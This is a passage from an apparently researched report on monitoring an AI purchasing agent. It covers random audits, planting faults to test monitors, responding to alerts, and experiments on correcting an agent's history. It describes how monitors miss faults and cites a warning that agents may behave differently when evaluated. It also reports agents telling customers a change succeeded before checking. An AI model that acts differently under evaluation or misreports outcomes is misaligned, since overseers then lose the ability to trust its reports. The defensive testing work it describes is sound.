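| Total | 21,610 | 122 | | 11.8 |

The work would take about one and a half full-time people. Counting the shelf for all 10,000 decisions would take more than 800 hours a day. Nearly all of the many queries go to the company's own delivery and sales records, so the company can run them in one overnight batch.

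The estimate depends most on how often the stock record disagrees with deliveries minus sales. A wrong record stays wrong until somebody corrects it, so there will be far more than 40 disagreements on the first night. If each source is wrong for 2% of items and the errors are independent, nearly 400 items will disagree, and counting them will take about 33 hours. After that, people only have to deal with new errors.

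### Random audits of real outcomes

Every other check in the table looks for a particular kind of error, but a *random audit* doesn't require any idea of what might go wrong. Someone picks decisions at random, finds out what was actually on the shelf at the time, and works out whether the agent should have placed an order. The audit can reveal a missed delivery, a theft or a fault that nobody has thought of.

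If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* audits find at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At 50 audits a day, 300 audits take six days.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when audits find no failures. After *n* such audits, the limit is about 3/*n* with about 95% confidence, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. As in the earlier test for shared errors, 300 audits without a failure put the rate below 1%. The limit applies only to the period of the audits. If an update to the stock service later breaks the filter, the earlier results are no evidence about the new version, and the count has to start again.

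Audits find rare failures slowly. If 0.1% of decisions are wrong, 50 audits a day find an average of 0.05 failures, so the expected wait for the first one is 20 days. By then the agent has made about 200 wrong decisions. Reaching a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 60 days. Audits therefore can't replace the targeted checks, which can find an ignored filter on the first day.

The company can also audit decisions that raised no alarm to estimate how many failures the other checks miss. Suppose the checks find 30 real failures a day, and a month of audits finds 6 failures in 1,500 unflagged decisions, or 0.4%. If roughly 9,900 decisions a day go unflagged, the checks miss about 40 failures a day and catch 30 out of 70, or 43%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 6 failures, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 67%.

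If auditors miscount 1% of shelves, 1,500 audits will produce about 15 false failures along with the 6 real ones, so someone should recount before recording a failure. It also helps if auditors count before looking at the stock record, because they may otherwise stop when they reach the expected number. They also have to allow for sales and deliveries since the decision. Counting the shelf in warehouse B won't reveal that the manager meant warehouse D, so for a few of the audits someone should ask the manager what the instruction was for.

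### Planting false premises

If a monitor never raises an alarm, the system may have no faults, or the monitor may be broken. In *sabotage validation*, someone who has added a new check deliberately creates the fault it should catch, confirms that the check raises an alarm, and then removes the fault. Wu discovered the 67 empty checks this way, because they raised no alarm. The practice also exposed checks that searched the system's files for a certain piece of text and found it in their own code.

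The purchasing company can test its whole monitor in a similar way:

1. Copy the agent, the harness, the monitor and a day's records into an environment that can't place real orders or payments.
2. Change one fact, for example by making the copied stock service ignore the filter.
3. Run the agent on the changed copy and on an unchanged one.
4. Record whether the false fact reached the agent, whether it changed the decision, and whether the monitor raised an alarm in time.

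The unchanged runs give the false-alarm rate. Anthropic similarly advises developers to test cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't.

Planted faults sometimes have no effect, so it is important to check for this. In 118 of 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the tool call that was supposed to go wrong. In another 84, a fault meant to remove or alter part of the data changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. That fault occurred in 307 runs, so a monitor that caught every real error would have flagged only 223 of them. Counting the other 84 as misses would lower its detection rate from 100% to 73%.

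Tests should also account for when evidence and alarms appear. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted four kinds of false fact in 1,191 runs of simulated customer service. One fault stopped a change to a flight reservation while the tool still reported success. The agent could detect this by reading the reservation, but some agents did so only after telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 44 runs, the agent relied on a false fact and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the fact in only 17 of those runs, so the 44 can't all be counted as cases of ignored evidence. Similarly, a correct alarm that comes after an irreversible payment should count as a miss.

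He and colleagues accept evidence against a false fact only if the tester hasn't altered its source to match that fact. A company should likewise record which sources the tester changed, and score tests that leave the delivery and sales records intact separately from those that don't.

Tests should also score obvious faults separately from plausible ones, because a monitor could score well on a mixture of the two just by catching timeouts. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests timeouts and malformed outputs separately from cases where a wrong but plausible result replaces a correct one.

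Some of the faults should come from a person who doesn't know how the monitor works. Panthi and Abdelfattah's rules caught fewer than half of the faults that such a person wrote. Wu ran 16 destructive scenarios, 10 based on past incidents and 6 aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu added new ones. The final score shows that the repairs worked, but it doesn't measure how well the checks would catch a new kind of fault. A company needs some new faults for every round of testing, and can keep the old ones to check that later changes don't break anything.

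The 3/*n* rule also works for these tests. If the monitor catches all of 60 fresh faults, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar faults. But real faults may be harder to catch than the ones people think to plant, and only audits can measure that. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the test runs should look like ordinary ones.

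### After an alert

Suppose the monitor discovers that the stock service ignores the filter. The company then has to do more than correct one count:

1. Pause every decision that relies on the filter, not just the one that triggered the alert.
2. Correct the filter name and confirm a few counts on the shelf.
3. Search the logs for earlier decisions that used a wrong count.
4. Place the missing orders and cancel any unneeded ones.
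5. Give the agent correct information and let it continue.

A pause needs a time limit, because the shelf keeps emptying while the agent waits. AWS recommends passing the case to a second reviewer or using a safe default if nobody responds. A payment can usually wait, but for stock, the company could order 50 units if nobody has counted the shelf by the evening. That covers five days of sales if the shelf is nearly empty, and ties up little money if it is full.

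Repairs can cause new errors, such as duplicate orders. If a service places an order but fails to send its reply, an agent that retries will create a second one. Mansoor and colleagues built a harness that checks for the result of the first attempt before retrying. It also sends an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In a simulation, this reduced duplicate actions while agents completed about as many tasks. The key doesn't prevent duplication of an order that an employee has already placed by phone, so whoever places the missing orders has to check for those as well.

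### Should the agent's history still show the mistake?

Deleting the error from the agent's history lets the agent continue as if nothing had happened, but it doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as placing a mistaken order. Deletion can work if the agent hasn't acted yet, as returning to a saved state did in Yi and colleagues' experiment with faulty chips.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They used tasks in which an agent fills in a plan, such as the meals for a week, by looking up the right entry for each slot. They stopped the agent at 319 points where it had saved a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then each continued from those points with four versions of the history, always with the wrong entry still in the plan. The score is the share of the next few unfinished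 or wrong slots that were correct at the end.

| Version of the history | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Unchanged, plus a true note about the mistake and the right entry | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the right entry | 43.7% |

The models did worse with the rewritten history than with no correction, even though it contained the right answer. A likely reason is that a model has no reason to return to a slot that seems finished, but this can't be the whole explanation, because more of the loss came from other slots. The true note helped mainly with the slot it named. In a separate test, a note that pointed out the mistake without giving the right entry had no clear effect, so it is worth checking what the right entry is before correcting the agent.

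In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, the simulated apps from Advani's study. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then independently varied whether the tool's reply reported success or failure and whether the change was in the database. The table shows how often the same two models went on to complete the whole task.

| State of the database | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
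|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change is present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

The models did better when the reply matched the database. False failure reports also led to duplicates. In tasks where the original step had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report. A purchasing agent might order the same 200 units twice this way. Six more models were tested, and for six of the eight in total, the effect of the reply clearly depended on the state of the database.

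The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of truth, because the true note and the rewritten history also differed in who seemed to be speaking and where the information appeared. The statement in the failure reply that no data had changed may have encouraged some of the duplicates. Pakhomov and colleagues also wrote the edits themselves, so they didn't test any software that companies use to shorten or repair histories.

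For the purchasing agent, the safest reading is that the history should match the world. If the harness catches a false count before the agent acts, it can remove the count and restore an earlier state. If the agent has already ordered 200 units because of a false count of 40, the order should stay in the history with a note: "The count of 40 was wrong. Warehouse B holds 260 units, and the order for 200 is still open." The agent can then cancel the order, or at least allow for the delivery when it next decides whether to buy more.
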